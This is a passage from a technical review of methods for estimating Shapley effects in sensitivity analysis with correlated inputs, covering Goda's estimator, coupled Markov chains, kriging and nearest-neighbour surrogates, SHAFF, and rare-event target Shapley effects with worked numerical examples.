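Goda compared this estimator with the random-permutation method on a function of ten independent inputs, using about 180,000 runs for each. The new estimator's expected squared error was about a tenth as large. Its confidence intervals were narrower for less important inputs, while the older method's had almost the same width for all inputs. Replacing an input with little influence barely changes the output, so its gains vary little between repetitions. Goda also describes a version that uses each x as the y of the previous repetition.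 This reduces the number of runs to dN + 1, but neighbouring repetitions are then dependent, so the simple formula for the standard error no longer applies.

With dependent inputs, replacing values one at a time fails for the same reason as ordinary pick-freeze. Goda's method drops y and instead, at each step, draws all the replaced inputs afresh from their distribution given the inputs that still have their values from x. The estimate is still right on average and still takes (d + 1)N model runs, but each step now changes all the replaced inputs, not only the latest one, which adds noise. For a sum of ten independent normal inputs with equal variances and Var(Y) = 1, the variance of an input's gain in one repetition is 0.2 when one y is used for every step and about 1.06 with fresh draws at every step, so the same accuracy takes about five times as many runs.

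### Drawing from conditional distributions

All these methods assume that the analyst can draw any group of inputs given any values of the others. How hard that is depends on how the joint distribution was built.

It is easy when the inputs are jointly normal. Let K be the known inputs and U the unknown ones, and write Σ_UK for the block of the covariance matrix with rows in U and columns in K. Given x_K, the unknown inputs are again jointly normal, with

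- mean μ_U + Σ_UK·Σ_KK⁻¹·(x_K − μ_K)
- covariance Σ_UU − Σ_UK·Σ_KK⁻¹·Σ_KU

The covariance does not depend on the known values, so the analyst computes it once for each set.

A Gaussian copula needs two extra conversions. It represents each continuous input by a standard normal score, and R is the correlation matrix of these scores. To draw the unknown inputs:

1. Convert each known value to its percentile, F_k(x_k), and the percentile to a normal score, z_k = Φ⁻¹(F_k(x_k)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution.
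2. Apply the two formulas above to the scores, with means of zero and R in place of Σ.
3. Draw the unknown scores from the resulting normal distribution.
4. Convert each score back, x_j = F_j⁻¹(Φ(z_j)).

Suppose X1 is uniform between 0 and 1, X2 is exponential with mean 10, and their normal scores have a correlation of 0.5. If X1 = 0.9, its score is 1.28, so the score of X2 has mean 0.64 and standard deviation √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87. The median of X2 is then 13.4, its 74th percentile when X1 is unknown, compared with a median of 6.9 when X1 is unknown.

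Experts often state rank correlations instead of correlations between scores. For a Gaussian copula, a rank correlation r_s corresponds to a score correlation of 2·sin(π·r_s/6), so 0.5 becomes 0.518. After converting a matrix, the analyst should check that it is still a valid correlation matrix, because correlations chosen separately for each pair can be inconsistent with one another.

Conditional sampling is harder for hierarchical models. In a flood model, for instance, the analyst may draw the uncertain parameters of the flood distribution and then draw a flood from it. This makes joint samples easy to generate, but a Shapley effect also requires the distribution of the parameters given a particular flood, which usually has no standard form. Hirono and Goda stress that a good sampler for the joint distribution does not supply one for the conditional distribution of every subset of inputs.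 An analyst who has only a fixed sample, and no formula for the distribution, can approximate conditional draws with the nearest neighbours in the sample.

### Coupled Markov chains

The usual tool for distributions of this kind is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). It makes a sequence of small random changes to the inputs, following rules that bring the sequence gradually closer to the target distribution. A chain that stops early is still influenced by its starting point, so its estimates are biased. Hirono and Goda's method (October 2026) adapts Goda's estimator to such chains and corrects the bias.

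Each repetition starts with a joint draw x and a random order of the inputs. For each step of the order, one chain varies the inputs up to that step and holds the others at their values in x. All the chains start at x and use the same random numbers, so neighbouring chains tend to move together and the differences between them are less noisy.

To remove the bias, a second chain follows each main chain one step behind, again with the same random numbers. Both chains start at x and follow the same rules, so they have the same distribution at any given step. The average difference between the main chain at step t and the second chain at step t − 1 therefore equals the average change in the main chain's result from step t − 1 to step t. Adding up these differences moves the estimate from its early value to its long-run value. Once the two chains meet they stay together, so every later difference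 is zero and the sum can stop. Hirono and Goda prove that, under suitable conditions, the resulting estimates of the effects, before division by Var(Y), are unbiased, have finite variance and need a finite expected amount of computation.

One of the three test models is an Ising model with eight inputs in a ring, each either +1 or −1 and tending to match its neighbours. It has only 256 states, so the exact effects are known. With 8,192 repetitions, the corrected estimates averaged over 50 trials were all within 1.6 standard errors of the exact values. With uncorrected chains of the same length, the estimated total variance converged to 3.278, whereas the true value is 3.371. This bias doesn't shrink with more repetitions. The uncorrected chains started at x and probably stopped while still too close to it, which would make the squared differences too small.

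The flood model has nine inputs: two uncertain parameters of the flood distribution, the flood loads in two periods, and five hydraulic quantities. Its output is the highest water level over the two periods. The two parameters are not in the formula for the water level and affect it only through the loads. When the parameters had wide ranges, each had an effect of about 0.9%, with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The third model calculates the conductivity of a square of material divided into nine cells, each with a conductivity of 1 or 10. The central cell had the largest effect, about 15%.

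In the flood and material models, sharing random numbers across steps cut the variance of the estimates by 60% to 78% compared with independent chains. With about 5,100 runs of the flood model, the typical error fell by 52% for narrow parameter ranges and 39% for wide ones. At this budget, short chains without the bias correction were as accurate as corrected ones for narrow ranges and slightly more accurate for wide ones, because the correction adds some noise.

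Hirono and Goda also compared their method with exact conditional draws. In the Ising model, exact draws that shared random numbers needed 73,728 runs, compared with 475,005 for the coupled chains, and were about 3.3 times as efficient after accounting for accuracy. In the flood model, sharing random numbers between exact draws cut the variance by a factor of 3 to 3.7. So an analyst with normal inputs or a Gaussian copula doesn't need Markov chains but can still benefit from shared random numbers. The evidence is more limited for models without an exact sampler, because Hirono and Goda chose test cases they could check against exact draws, and none had more than nine inputs.

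### Confidence intervals and negative estimates

Each random order, or each of Goda's repetitions, gives one estimated gain per input, and the estimate for an input is the average of its gains. The standard error is the standard deviation of those gains divided by the square root of their number, and the estimate plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Computing the interval needs no additional model runs.

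The Shapley effect itself is a ratio, because the analyst divides by an estimated variance. Hirono and Goda give the standard error for this case. If D_r is an input's gain in repetition r, A_r is the sum of all inputs' gains in that repetition, and s is the estimated share, the squared standard error is

Σ (D_r − s·A_r)² / [N·(N − 1)·V²]

where N is the number of repetitions and V is the estimated output variance. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque added bootstrap intervals to the two algorithms of Song and colleagues. A bootstrap draws repeatedly from the results already computed, recalculates the estimate each time, and uses the spread of the recalculated values as a measure of the error.

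To decide whether one input ranks above another, the analyst should compute the interval for the difference between their gains. The two estimates are correlated because they come from the same repetitions, so comparing their separate intervals can mislead in either direction.

These intervals measure only random error. In the Ising test, 95% intervals from the corrected chains contained the true value 94.75% of the time, but those from uncorrected chains did so only 83.25% of the time because bias had shifted their centres. Heavy tails can also make the intervals unreliable. Goda's proof that the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N requires the average of Y⁴ to be finite. A model that multiplies several lognormal inputs can meet this condition and still have a few extreme runs that dominate the estimate, making the intervals unreliable until the sample is very large.

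True Shapley effects are never negative, but estimates can be, because they average differences between noisy numbers. Iooss and Prieur obtained some negative values for the weld model, and the random-permutation method produced one for the least important of ten inputs in Goda's test. Setting negative estimates to zero would bias the small effects upwards and make the shares add up to more than one, so it is better to report the negative values with their intervals.

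An estimate several standard errors below zero suggests a mistake in the method. In the flood model with narrow ranges, the uncorrected chains gave one of the parameters an effect of −0.00305 (in squared output units) with a standard error of 0.0007. That is more than four standard errors below zero, which would very rarely happen by chance.

### A budget for a ten-input spreadsheet

Suppose a spreadsheet model has ten inputs linked by a Gaussian copula and recalculates 1,000 times per second. The analyst wants to estimate each Shapley effect to within 1 percentage point at 95% confidence, which requires a standard error of 0.5 points.

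The number of runs depends on the model, but a sum of ten independent normal inputs with equal variances gives a starting point, since its error has an exact formula. With Var(Y) = 1, the estimated gain of an input in one random order has a variance of 0.57 if each worth comes from three draws. A standard error of 0.005 therefore takes 0.57/0.005² = 22,800 orders at 27 runs each, plus 10,000 runs for the output variance. The same reasoning for the other methods gives:

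| Method | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| All orders, three draws per worth | At least 98 million | 27 hours |
| Random orders, three draws per worth | 626,000 | 10 minutes |
| Goda's estimator, fresh draws at each step | 464,000 | 8 minutes |
| Each set once, three draws per repetition | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| Goda's estimator, shared random numbers | 88,000 | 1.5 minutes |

The last row is the most optimistic for a correlated model. When inputs are independent and the steps share random numbers, each step changes only one input, but correlation makes the other released inputs move as well. To share random numbers under a copula, the analyst draws ten standard normal numbers per repetition, one for each input, and uses them to build the conditional scores at every step. This usually lowers the variance, although Hirono and Goda note that it isn't guaranteed to.

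A pilot can replace the guess with a measured standard error. The analyst prepares the conditional covariance matrices, at most 1,022 of them, and then runs 1,000 repetitions, which take 11,000 model runs and 11 seconds. Suppose the largest standard error is 2 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.5 points requires (2/0.5)² = 16 times as many repetitions, or 176,000 model runs and about three minutes. Halving the standard error again would take four times as long.

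The estimate soon becomes more precise than our knowledge of the inputs. In the running example, the effect of X1 was 0.2 with independent inputs and 0.339 with a correlation of 0.5, a difference of about 14 percentage points. If experts are unsure of the correlations, the analyst will learn more from repeating the three-minute calculation with several plausible correlation matrices than from narrowing the interval for one.

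## What can be done with a slow model or a fixed sample?

A fast spreadsheet finishes the 88,000 runs in a minute and a half, but a simulation that needs ten minutes per run would take about 20 months. An analyst with such a slow model can fit a surrogate model to a few hundred runs and apply the usual estimators to the surrogate. If nobody can run the model and the analyst has only a table of past inputs and outputs, the analyst has to estimate the worths from similar rows of the table or from a statistical model fitted to it.

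### Kriging

Kriging, or Gaussian process regression, treats the slow model as one draw from a random process in which nearby inputs give similar outputs. The analyst chooses a trend, often a linear function, and a correlation function that describes how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Iooss and Prieur use the Matérn 5/2 function, in which the outputs at two points a distance h apart have correlation

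(1 + √5·h/θ + 5h²/(3θ²))·exp(−√5·h/θ)

Each input has its own correlation length θ, which the analyst estimates from the runs. The prediction at a new point x is then

m(x) = trend at x + r(x)ᵀ·R⁻¹·(recorded outputs − trend at the recorded runs)

where r(x) lists the correlations between x and the recorded runs, and R holds the correlations among the runs themselves.

If the only run is at a distance of θ from the new point, the correlation between the outputs at the two points is 0.52. If the recorded output was 10 units above the trend, kriging therefore predicts 5.2 units above it at the new point. The prediction's standard deviation is 85% of what it would be without the run. At the run itself, the correlation is 1 and kriging returns the recorded output with no uncertainty.

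To check a surrogate, the analyst compares its predictions with the model's outputs on runs that were not used to fit the surrogate. The predictivity, Q², is one minus the mean squared prediction error divided by the output variance. It is 1 for a perfect surrogate, 0 for one that is only as accurate as always predicting the mean, and negative for a worse one.

Iooss and Prieur tested the approach on the Ishigami function with X1 and X3 correlated. They fitted surrogates to 50, 100 and 200 runs and got predictivities of 0.78, 0.88 and 0.98. They estimated the Shapley effects with 82,000 evaluations of each surrogate. The effects from the 200-run surrogate were satisfactorily close to those from the function itself, but precision fell quickly as predictivity decreased.

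A predictivity of 0.88 means that the surrogate misses 12% of the output variance, but it doesn't show which inputs the missing part belongs to. For example, suppose Y = X1 + X2·X3 with independent standard normal inputs. The best linear surrogate is X1 alone, which has a predictivity of 0.5. Its Shapley effects are 1, 0 and 0, while the true ones are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Evaluating the surrogate more times would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct this difference.

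The surrogate replaces the model but not the input distribution, so the analyst still needs conditional sampling. The distribution also affects where to run the slow model. Runs that follow the joint distribution make the surrogate more accurate where the estimator will use it than runs spread over all combinations of input values, many of which correlated inputs rarely reach. They also avoid impossible combinations.

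### Including the surrogate's error in the intervals

The usual confidence interval measures only random error and treats the surrogate as if it were the true model. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque include the surrogate's error by adapting a method that Le Gratiet, Cannamela and Iooss published in 2014 for Sobol' indices. It uses the fact that kriging gives a whole distribution of functions that agree with the recorded runs:

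1. Fit the process to the recorded runs.
2. Draw, once, all the input values that the Shapley estimator needs.
3. Draw one function from the process, evaluate it at those inputs and compute the Shapley effects.
4. Bootstrap the outputs many times, recomputing the effects each time.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new functions. Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque use 300.

The spread of all the results gives an interval that covers both the surrogate error and the Monte Carlo error. To separate them, the analyst averages the effects over the resamples for each function. The variance of these averages across functions is the surrogate's part. Averaging over functions for each resample, then taking the variance across resamples, gives the Monte Carlo part. This split leaves out any variance that arises only from the two errors in combination.

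Their first test used a sum of three normal inputs, two of them with a correlation of 0.7. A surrogate fitted to only ten runs had a predictivity of 0.90, and its error was larger than the Monte Carlo error, although they had deliberately kept the Monte Carlo sample small. Their second test used the Ishigami function with independent inputs and a surrogate fitted to 200 runs, with a predictivity of 0.98. Estimates from 26,600 evaluations of the surrogate varied less than estimates from 4,600 runs of the function itself. For a model that is slow but easy to approximate, 200 runs and a surrogate can therefore work better than several thousand direct runs. The second test didn't cover correlated inputs, because no exact effects were available for comparison.

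Step 3 needs the most computing resources. The function's values at all the inputs are jointly normal, so drawing them directly requires a covariance matrix with one row per evaluation. That matrix takes up nearly 6 gigabytes for 26,600 evaluations and about 770 for 310,000. Large problems need an approximate way to draw the functions, or fewer evaluations.

Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque also found a problem unrelated to surrogates. When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, the coverage of their 90% intervals for the total Sobol' indices first approached 90% as the sample grew, then slowly moved away from it. At a correlation of 0.99, the true total indices of the two inputs lay outside the bootstrap distribution. They suspected a slight bias in the estimates and left the cause to later work. Total indices taken from a Shapley run with strongly correlated inputs are therefore worth checking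 against another estimator.

### The weld inspection study

Iooss and Prieur tested factor fixing on ATHENA2D, a weld simulation developed by the French electricity company EDF. The output they studied is the strongest ultrasound echo from a defect in a steel weld 40 mm thick. Seven of the 11 inputs are grain orientations, each describing one region of the weld.

Rupin and colleagues had analysed the same configuration in 2014 with 6,000 runs, treating all 11 inputs as independent. Only one input had a total index below 5%, interactions made up about 30% of the output variance, and the orientations had a major influence. They acknowledged that independence was a strong simplification, since welding makes the orientations of neighbouring regions depend on each other.

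Iooss and Prieur kept the means and standard deviations, made all the inputs normal and added correlations that engineers had estimated from physical models of welding and solidification. Orientations 5, 6 and 7 have correlations of 0.84 to 0.96 with one another. Orientations 1 to 4 have correlations between 0.25 and 0.80, and orientation 4 is negatively correlated with orientations 5 to 7. Nobody had stored the 6,000 earlier runs, and there was time for only a few hundred new ones. Iooss and Prieur spread 500 runs evenly over the joint distribution and fitted a kriging surrogate with a predictivity of 0.87. A linear model reached only 0.25, so a formula for linear models would have been useless.

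| Inputs | Shapley effect |
|---|---|
| Orientations 1 and 3 | Over 20% each |
| Orientation 2 | 11% |
| Orientations 4 to 7 and the elastic coefficient C11 | 6% to 8% each |
| The elastic coefficients C13, C33 and C55 | Under 3% each |

Iooss and Prieur call this grouping questionable because of the remaining uncertainty. Their 95% intervals cover only the error from sampling the orders, not the error from the surrogate. The surrogate misses 13% of the variance, more than twice what the three smallest inputs account for together.

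Iooss and Prieur also measured the 5.3% fall in variance from fixing those three inputs on the surrogate, so it has the same limitation. It agrees with the sum of the three effects, about 6%, which confirms the arithmetic of the Shapley effects but does not show whether ATHENA2D would behave the same way. Checking that directly would be hard with so few runs. If the output were roughly normal, the ratio of two variances from separate batches of 500 runs would have a standard error of about 9%, too large to detect a 5.3% change.

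They also refitted the surrogate to the first 100, 200, 300 and 400 runs. The predictivity was negative for the two smallest samples, then 0.29 and 0.55. Yet the smallest samples gave effects fairly close to the final ones, and most of the effects had settled by 300 runs. Iooss and Prieur take this as a reason for confidence. I give it less weight, because a surrogate that predicts worse than the mean can't have captured much of the code's behaviour. The effects may have been stable partly because all the surrogates have the same strongly correlated inputs, and the correlations even out the shares whatever the function is.

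Compared with the earlier study, orientations 1, 2 and 3 became more important and orientation 7 less important, while orientations 4, 5 and 6 stayed about the same. The effect of the elastic coefficient C33 fell from above 9% to below 3%. Iooss and Prieur attribute the differences to the correlations, but they compare normalised total indices with Shapley effects, and this alone can change the shares. For Y = X1 + X2·X3 with independent standard normal inputs, the normalised total index of X2 is 33% and its Shapley effect is 25%. Since C33 is independent of every other input, part of its fall could come from the change of index. Computing Shapley effects under independence with the new surrogate would have isolated the effect of the correlations without new runs of ATHENA2D.

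### Nearest neighbours

With only a table of inputs and outputs, the analyst can't draw some inputs while holding the others fixed. Broto and colleagues approximate such draws with similar rows. Estimating the remaining variance when X1 is known takes four steps:

1. Pick a row of the table at random.
2. Find the three rows whose values of X1 are closest to the value in that row, counting the row itself.
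3. Compute the sample variance of their three outputs.
4. Repeat for many rows and average the results.

In the running example, three neighbouring rows might have X1 values of 1.00, 0.97 and 1.04 and outputs of 0.4, 3.1 and 1.8. The sample variance of the outputs is 1.8. The average of such variances over many rows comes close to the true value of 3. The small differences in X1 also contribute to the variance, and this error shrinks as the table grows and the neighbours get closer.

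If the model can still be run, the analyst can remove part of this error. The second version of the method combines the chosen row's X1 with each neighbour's X2 and runs the model on the new combinations, so the three outputs share exactly the same X1.

Broto and colleagues prove that both versions converge to the true Shapley effects as the table and the number of searches grow, if the model's output is bounded and the inputs have a bounded, almost everywhere continuous joint density. The inputs may be numbers or categories. For a smooth model on a bounded region where the joint density stays above a positive constant, the guaranteed error of one estimated worth shrinks roughly as N^(−1/(2k)), where N is the number of rows and k is the number of inputs the neighbours have to match. Halving this error takes four times as many rows when k is 1 and 2¹⁸ = 262,144 times as many when k is 9.

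The reason is that neighbours are far apart when they must agree on many inputs at once. Suppose 10,000 rows are spread evenly over inputs that range from 0 to 1. A box that contains three rows on average has the following width along each input:

| Inputs to match | Width of the box |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.017 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.41 |

With nine inputs to match, even neighbouring rows can differ by 40% of each input's range. Strong correlation can help, because correlated rows fill only part of the space and lie closer together.

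The method did better in practice than these numbers suggest. Broto and colleagues repeated their test with ten correlated normal inputs and the same budget of 54,000 model runs. With the input distribution known, the squared errors of the ten effects added up to 0.0059, a typical error of 2.4 percentage points per effect. With only a sample of 10,000 rows, the total was 0.0066 (2.6 points) when they ran the model on new combinations and 0.0074 (2.7 points) when they used the recorded outputs. Most of this error is random and would shrink with a larger budget, but the extra error from using neighbours would probably remain until the analyst had more rows.

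Their application to ozone measurements better shows the error on a small sample. The data have 1,041 rows and nine inputs, including temperature and ozone forecasts, wind and nitrogen dioxide. By the nearest-neighbour estimate, the nine inputs explained only 57% of the variance in ozone. Since the method requires the output to be a function of the inputs, Broto and colleagues fitted three statistical models to the data and analysed their predictions instead. The inputs completely determine each model's predictions, so they explain 100% of the variance, but the nearest-neighbour estimates were 91%, 93% and 90%.

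Broto and colleagues read these values as evidence that the models did not overfit. The values also include error from the method, since 7% to 10% of the variance appeared unexplained only because the neighbours were not close enough. An error of this size does not change the main result. All three models gave similar Shapley effects, with the temperature forecast first, the ozone forecast second and the other seven inputs far behind.

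### Random forests

*SHAFF* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2021) uses a random forest instead of neighbours. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree splits the rows by thresholds on the inputs and predicts the mean output of the rows in the same final group, or leaf. SHAFF fits the forest once and then works in three steps.

SHAFF first chooses which sets of inputs to evaluate, because 15 inputs already have over 32,000 subsets. It counts how often each set occurs along the paths of the trees and draws a few hundred sets at random, in proportion to those counts. Trees split on influential inputs first, so the sample favours sets that contain them. For each set drawn, SHAFF also includes the set of all the other inputs.

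The second step estimates how much of the variance each chosen set explains. To forecast Y from X1 alone, for example, SHAFF sends every row down the existing trees. At a split on X1 the row follows the usual branch, and at a split on any other input it follows both branches, so it can end up in several leaves. The forecast for a new value of X1 is the mean output of the rows that share all of its leaves. SHAFF compares the forecasts with the outputs of rows that the tree was not trained on. The set's worth is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the output variance.

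The third step uses a weighted regression to find the shares whose sums best match the estimated worths. If the regression included every set, its solution would be exactly the Shapley effects. In the running example, the worths are 0.571 for X1 and 0.893 for X2, and the shares must add up to one. If X1's share is b, X2's is 1 − b, and the regression minimises (0.571 − b)² + (0.893 − (1 − b))². The minimum is at b = (0.571 + 0.107)/2 = 0.339.

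SHAFF does not allow negative shares, so the analyst cannot use a clearly negative estimate as a warning sign. The shares add up to the fraction of variance that the forest explains, which is usually less than one.

Bénard and colleagues compared SHAFF with two other methods. Williamson and Feng's method retrains a forest for each set of inputs. SAGE, by Covert and colleagues, averages the unknown inputs over their ordinary distribution and so ignores correlation. Each error below is the sum of the absolute errors of all the effects.

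| Test | SHAFF | Retraining | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, 15 inputs, 3,000 rows | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| The same model plus 85 irrelevant inputs | 0.80 | 1.17 | 1.16 |
| Strong interactions and correlations, 15 inputs, 10,000 rows | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.18 |

In the test with interactions, only SHAFF ranked the inputs correctly. In the 15-input linear test, the forest explained about 86% of the variance, when 95% was explainable, which slightly lowered many of the estimates.

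The true effects in these tests add up to 0.95 because noise accounts for the other 5% of the variance. Reporting zero for every input would therefore give a total error of 0.95. With 100 inputs and 3,000 rows, SHAFF was only a little better than that, and the other two methods were worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Williamson and Feng, who recommend using twice as many sets as rows. That would be 6,000 here, but every method in the test used 500. When Bénard and colleagues used their own way of choosing sets with the retraining method, its error fell to 0.23 in the first test and 0.13 in the third, slightly better than SHAFF. So the choice of sets accounts for most of SHAFF's gain in accuracy, and the trick with the trees mainly saves time.

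SHAFF's estimates provably converge to the true effects as the number of rows grows, even with strongly dependent inputs. The proof requires a continuous model and inputs in a bounded box with a density bounded above and away from zero, which excludes untruncated normal inputs such as those in the paper's tests. It also requires the number of sampled sets to grow faster than the number of rows times the number of trees. With 3,000 rows and 500 trees, that product is 1.5 million, while the tests used 500 sets. The theorem therefore supports the method's design but does not cover the settings people will use.

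If another statistical model fits the data better than a forest, Bénard and colleagues suggest using it to generate a large new sample and running SHAFF on that sample. The same can be done with a kriging surrogate if the analyst can draw inputs from their joint distribution. This approach avoids conditional sampling.

### Software

The R package *sensitivity* contains the permutation algorithms of Song and colleagues and the nearest-neighbour method, implemented as shapleySubsetMc. Bénard and colleagues provide SHAFF separately, in R and C++.

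| Tool | What the analyst supplies | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation algorithms in *sensitivity* | A model or surrogate and a conditional sampler | Handled, if the sampler is right |
| shapleySubsetMc in *sensitivity* | A table of inputs and outputs | Handled approximately; the error grows with the number of inputs |
| SHAFF | A table of inputs and outputs | Handled approximately; depends on how well the forest fits |
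| SAGE | A fitted model and a table | Not handled |

Reported run times for shapleySubsetMc differ widely. Bénard and colleagues could not finish their experiments with ten inputs in 24 hours on 16 processor cores. Broto and colleagues analysed each of their ozone models, with nine inputs, in about five minutes on a personal computer. The number of neighbour searches may explain the difference. The ozone analysis used about 13,000, whereas searching from every row of a 10,000-row table for every subset of the ten inputs would take more than ten million. It is sensible to start with a small number of searches and increase it.

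Tools from machine learning need particular care. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, warn that standard explanation methods often perform poorly with highly correlated inputs, and that a surrogate adds further uncertainty. Bénard and colleagues used TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree ensembles by Lundberg and colleagues, to estimate the worths in the two 15-input tests. The total errors were 1.18 and 1.49, which are larger than the errors from reporting zero for every input.

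The running example is a quick test for any package, since its exact Shapley effects are 0.339 and 0.661. A package that returns about 0.2 and 0.8 has treated the inputs as independent, for example by fitting a Sobol' decomposition and splitting each share equally among the inputs involved, which is valid only without correlation. Values near 0.286 and 0.714 mean the package used the correlated sample but averaged the unknown input over its ordinary distribution. Its forecast of Y from X1 alone is then X1, with a mean squared error of 4, so X1 is worth 1 − 4/7 = 3/7. Likewise, X2 is worth 1 − 1/7 = 6/7, and Shapley's rule gives 2/7 and 5/7. The sample should be large enough to bring the error below 2 percentage points, because 0.286 and 0.339 are otherwise hard to tell apart.

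## What if the outcome is a rare event or a small probability?

An analyst who studies a flood may want to know which inputs drive the water level, which inputs determine whether the water overtops the dyke, or what makes an estimate of the flood's probability uncertain. The last two questions are easy to confuse. The output is yes or no for the second question, and for the third it is a number between 0 and 1 that is uncertain because the inputs to the estimate are. Both outputs may average 5%, but their variances differ, and so do the Shapley effects.

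### The variance of an event

Let Z be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and let p be its probability. The variance of Z is p(1 − p). Knowing the inputs in a set u changes the probability from p to P(Z = 1 | X_u), so the closed Sobol' index of the set is

c(u) = Var(P(Z = 1 | X_u)) / [p(1 − p)]

*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* applies Shapley's rule to these worths and calls the results target Shapley effects. Target Shapley effects keep the general properties of Shapley effects because Z is an output with finite variance.

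Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent conditions, A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.5. The risk is 0.05, and the variance of Z, the indicator of the catastrophe, is 0.05·0.95 = 0.0475. Learning A changes the risk to either 0.5 or 0, which explains 0.5²·0.1·0.9 = 0.0225 of the variance, or 47.4%. Learning B changes the risk to 0.1 or 0, which explains 0.0025, or 5.3%. The Shapley effect of A is the average of its share when learned first and its share when learned after B, (0.474 + 1 − 0.053)/2 = 0.711.

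Now let B have probability 0.9 when A holds, while its overall probability stays at 0.5.

| | Independent | B likely given A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Variance of Z | 0.0475 | 0.0819 |
| First-order index of A | 0.474 | 0.890 |
| First-order index of B | 0.053 | 0.099 |
| Target Shapley effect of A | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| Target Shapley effect of B | 0.29 | 0.10 |

A's larger share means that learning whether A holds removes most of the variance, 89% on average in the dependent case. It does not mean that preventing A is the better policy. Both conditions are necessary, so halving either the probability of A or the probability of B given A halves the risk. The choice between them depends on their cost and feasibility, which the shares do not measure. The shares also do not show that the dependence raised the risk from 0.05 to 0.09, because they always add up to one.

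A policy can change the shares without changing the risk. Suppose a measure prevents B whenever A is absent. The overall probability of B falls from 0.5 to 0.09, but the risk stays at 0.09 because B was harmless without A. B now occurs only in a catastrophe, so its share rises from 0.10 to 0.55.

The shares also depend on squaring the distance between P(Z = 1 | X_u) and p. The same paper defines a version that uses the absolute distance instead. For two independent necessary conditions, both versions give the same shares. In the dependent case, the absolute version gives A 0.72 and B 0.28, which keeps the ranking but makes A look much less dominant.

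### Do the shares even out as the event gets rarer?

If two independent conditions have probabilities a and b, the target Shapley effect of the first is (1 − a)(1 + b)/[2(1 − ab)]. The rarer condition always has the larger share. But if the probabilities in the example are divided by ten, to 0.01 and 0.05, the shares are nearly equal, at 0.52 and 0.48. Learning that one condition holds then hardly raises the risk, so nearly all the variance comes from the interaction, which Shapley's rule splits equally.

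The same thing happens more slowly in the running example, Y = X1 + X2 with standard deviations 1 and 2 and correlation 0.5. Let the event be that Y exceeds a threshold, and let p be its probability. Two values of Y that share the inputs in u, with the other inputs drawn separately, have a correlation equal to the closed index of u for Y. The worth of u for the event is (q − p²) / (p(1 − p)), where q is the probability that both values exceed the threshold.

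| Output | First-order index of X1 | First-order index of X2 | Effect of X1 | Effect of X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y itself | 0.571 | 0.893 | 0.339 | 0.661 |
| Event with p = 0.5 | 0.387 | 0.703 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| Event with p = 0.01 | 0.161 | 0.522 | 0.319 | 0.681 |
| Event with p = 0.0001 | 0.040 | 0.347 | 0.346 | 0.654 |

As the event becomes rarer, both first-order indices fall sharply toward zero because one large input is rarely enough to cause the event. The Shapley effects must therefore eventually approach one half each, but they barely change and are still far from one half at a probability of one in 10,000.

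*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* reports that the shares even out much faster in a model of the first French COVID-19 wave with 20 independent inputs. The event occurs when the peak number of intensive-care patients exceeds a given number of beds. At the lowest thresholds, the date the lockdown took effect has a share of more than 50%. At the highest, which only 2.2% of the 5,000 runs exceed, all the shares approach 1/20. The paper attributes this to interactions.

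Interactions are part of the explanation, but a failing estimator would produce the same pattern. The estimates come from nearest neighbours, and only about 110 rows contain the event. If neighbours are no more alike than random rows, the estimated remaining variance is the full variance, whichever inputs the analyst knows. Each ordering of the inputs then assigns all the variance to one input, and averaging over the orderings gives each input exactly 1/20 of the variance.

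The paper's flood model suggests that rare events are a problem for the nearest-neighbour method. The model has six inputs, and the water overtops the dyke with probability 0.0045. From 200,000 runs, the method attributes 24% of the variance to the flow rate, 23% to the friction coefficient, 17% to the downstream river level and about 12% to each of the other three inputs. One of those three is the length of the river stretch, which stays within 10 metres of 5,000. By the model's formula, that variation changes the water level by two or three millimetres. A 12% share for such an input is not credible, even allowing for its correlation of 0.3 with the river's width, which varies by under 2%. Only about 900 of the runs are floods, and when neighbouring runs differ in whether they flood, the method counts the difference as variance due to the inputs it did not match.

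### Why plain sampling fails

The relative standard error of a probability p estimated from N plain Monte Carlo runs is √((1 − p)/(Np)). For an event with probability 10⁻⁴, a relative standard error of 10% requires about a million runs, which yield about 100 events.

Estimating Shapley effects for a rare event takes many model runs, because the estimators described earlier compare a few runs at a time that share some inputs. With three draws per repetition and an event probability of p = 10⁻⁴, on average at most three repetitions in 10,000 contain an event. In the others, all three outputs are zero and so is their sample variance, so the estimate depends on the few repetitions that contain an event.

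Importance sampling draws the inputs from another distribution, g, that makes the event common, and corrects for this by weighting each run by f/g, where f is the true input density. The estimate of p is the average of the weights, counting runs without the event as zero. For example, a standard normal input exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135. Plain sampling needs about 74,000 draws to estimate this to within 10%. If the draws come from a normal distribution centred on 3, about 340 are enough. Half of them exceed 3, and each of those has a small weight (0.011 for a draw of exactly 3).

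Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio (2022), in *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, extend this to target Shapley effects. Their pick-freeze version works as follows for a set u:

1. Draw the inputs in u from g.
2. Draw the remaining inputs twice from g, given the values in u, and run the model on both combinations.
3. Multiply the two weighted outcomes. The inputs in u now count in both weights although the analyst drew them once, so multiply by g_u/f_u, the ratio of their densities, to remove one of the two corrections.
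4. Average over many repetitions and subtract an estimate of p².

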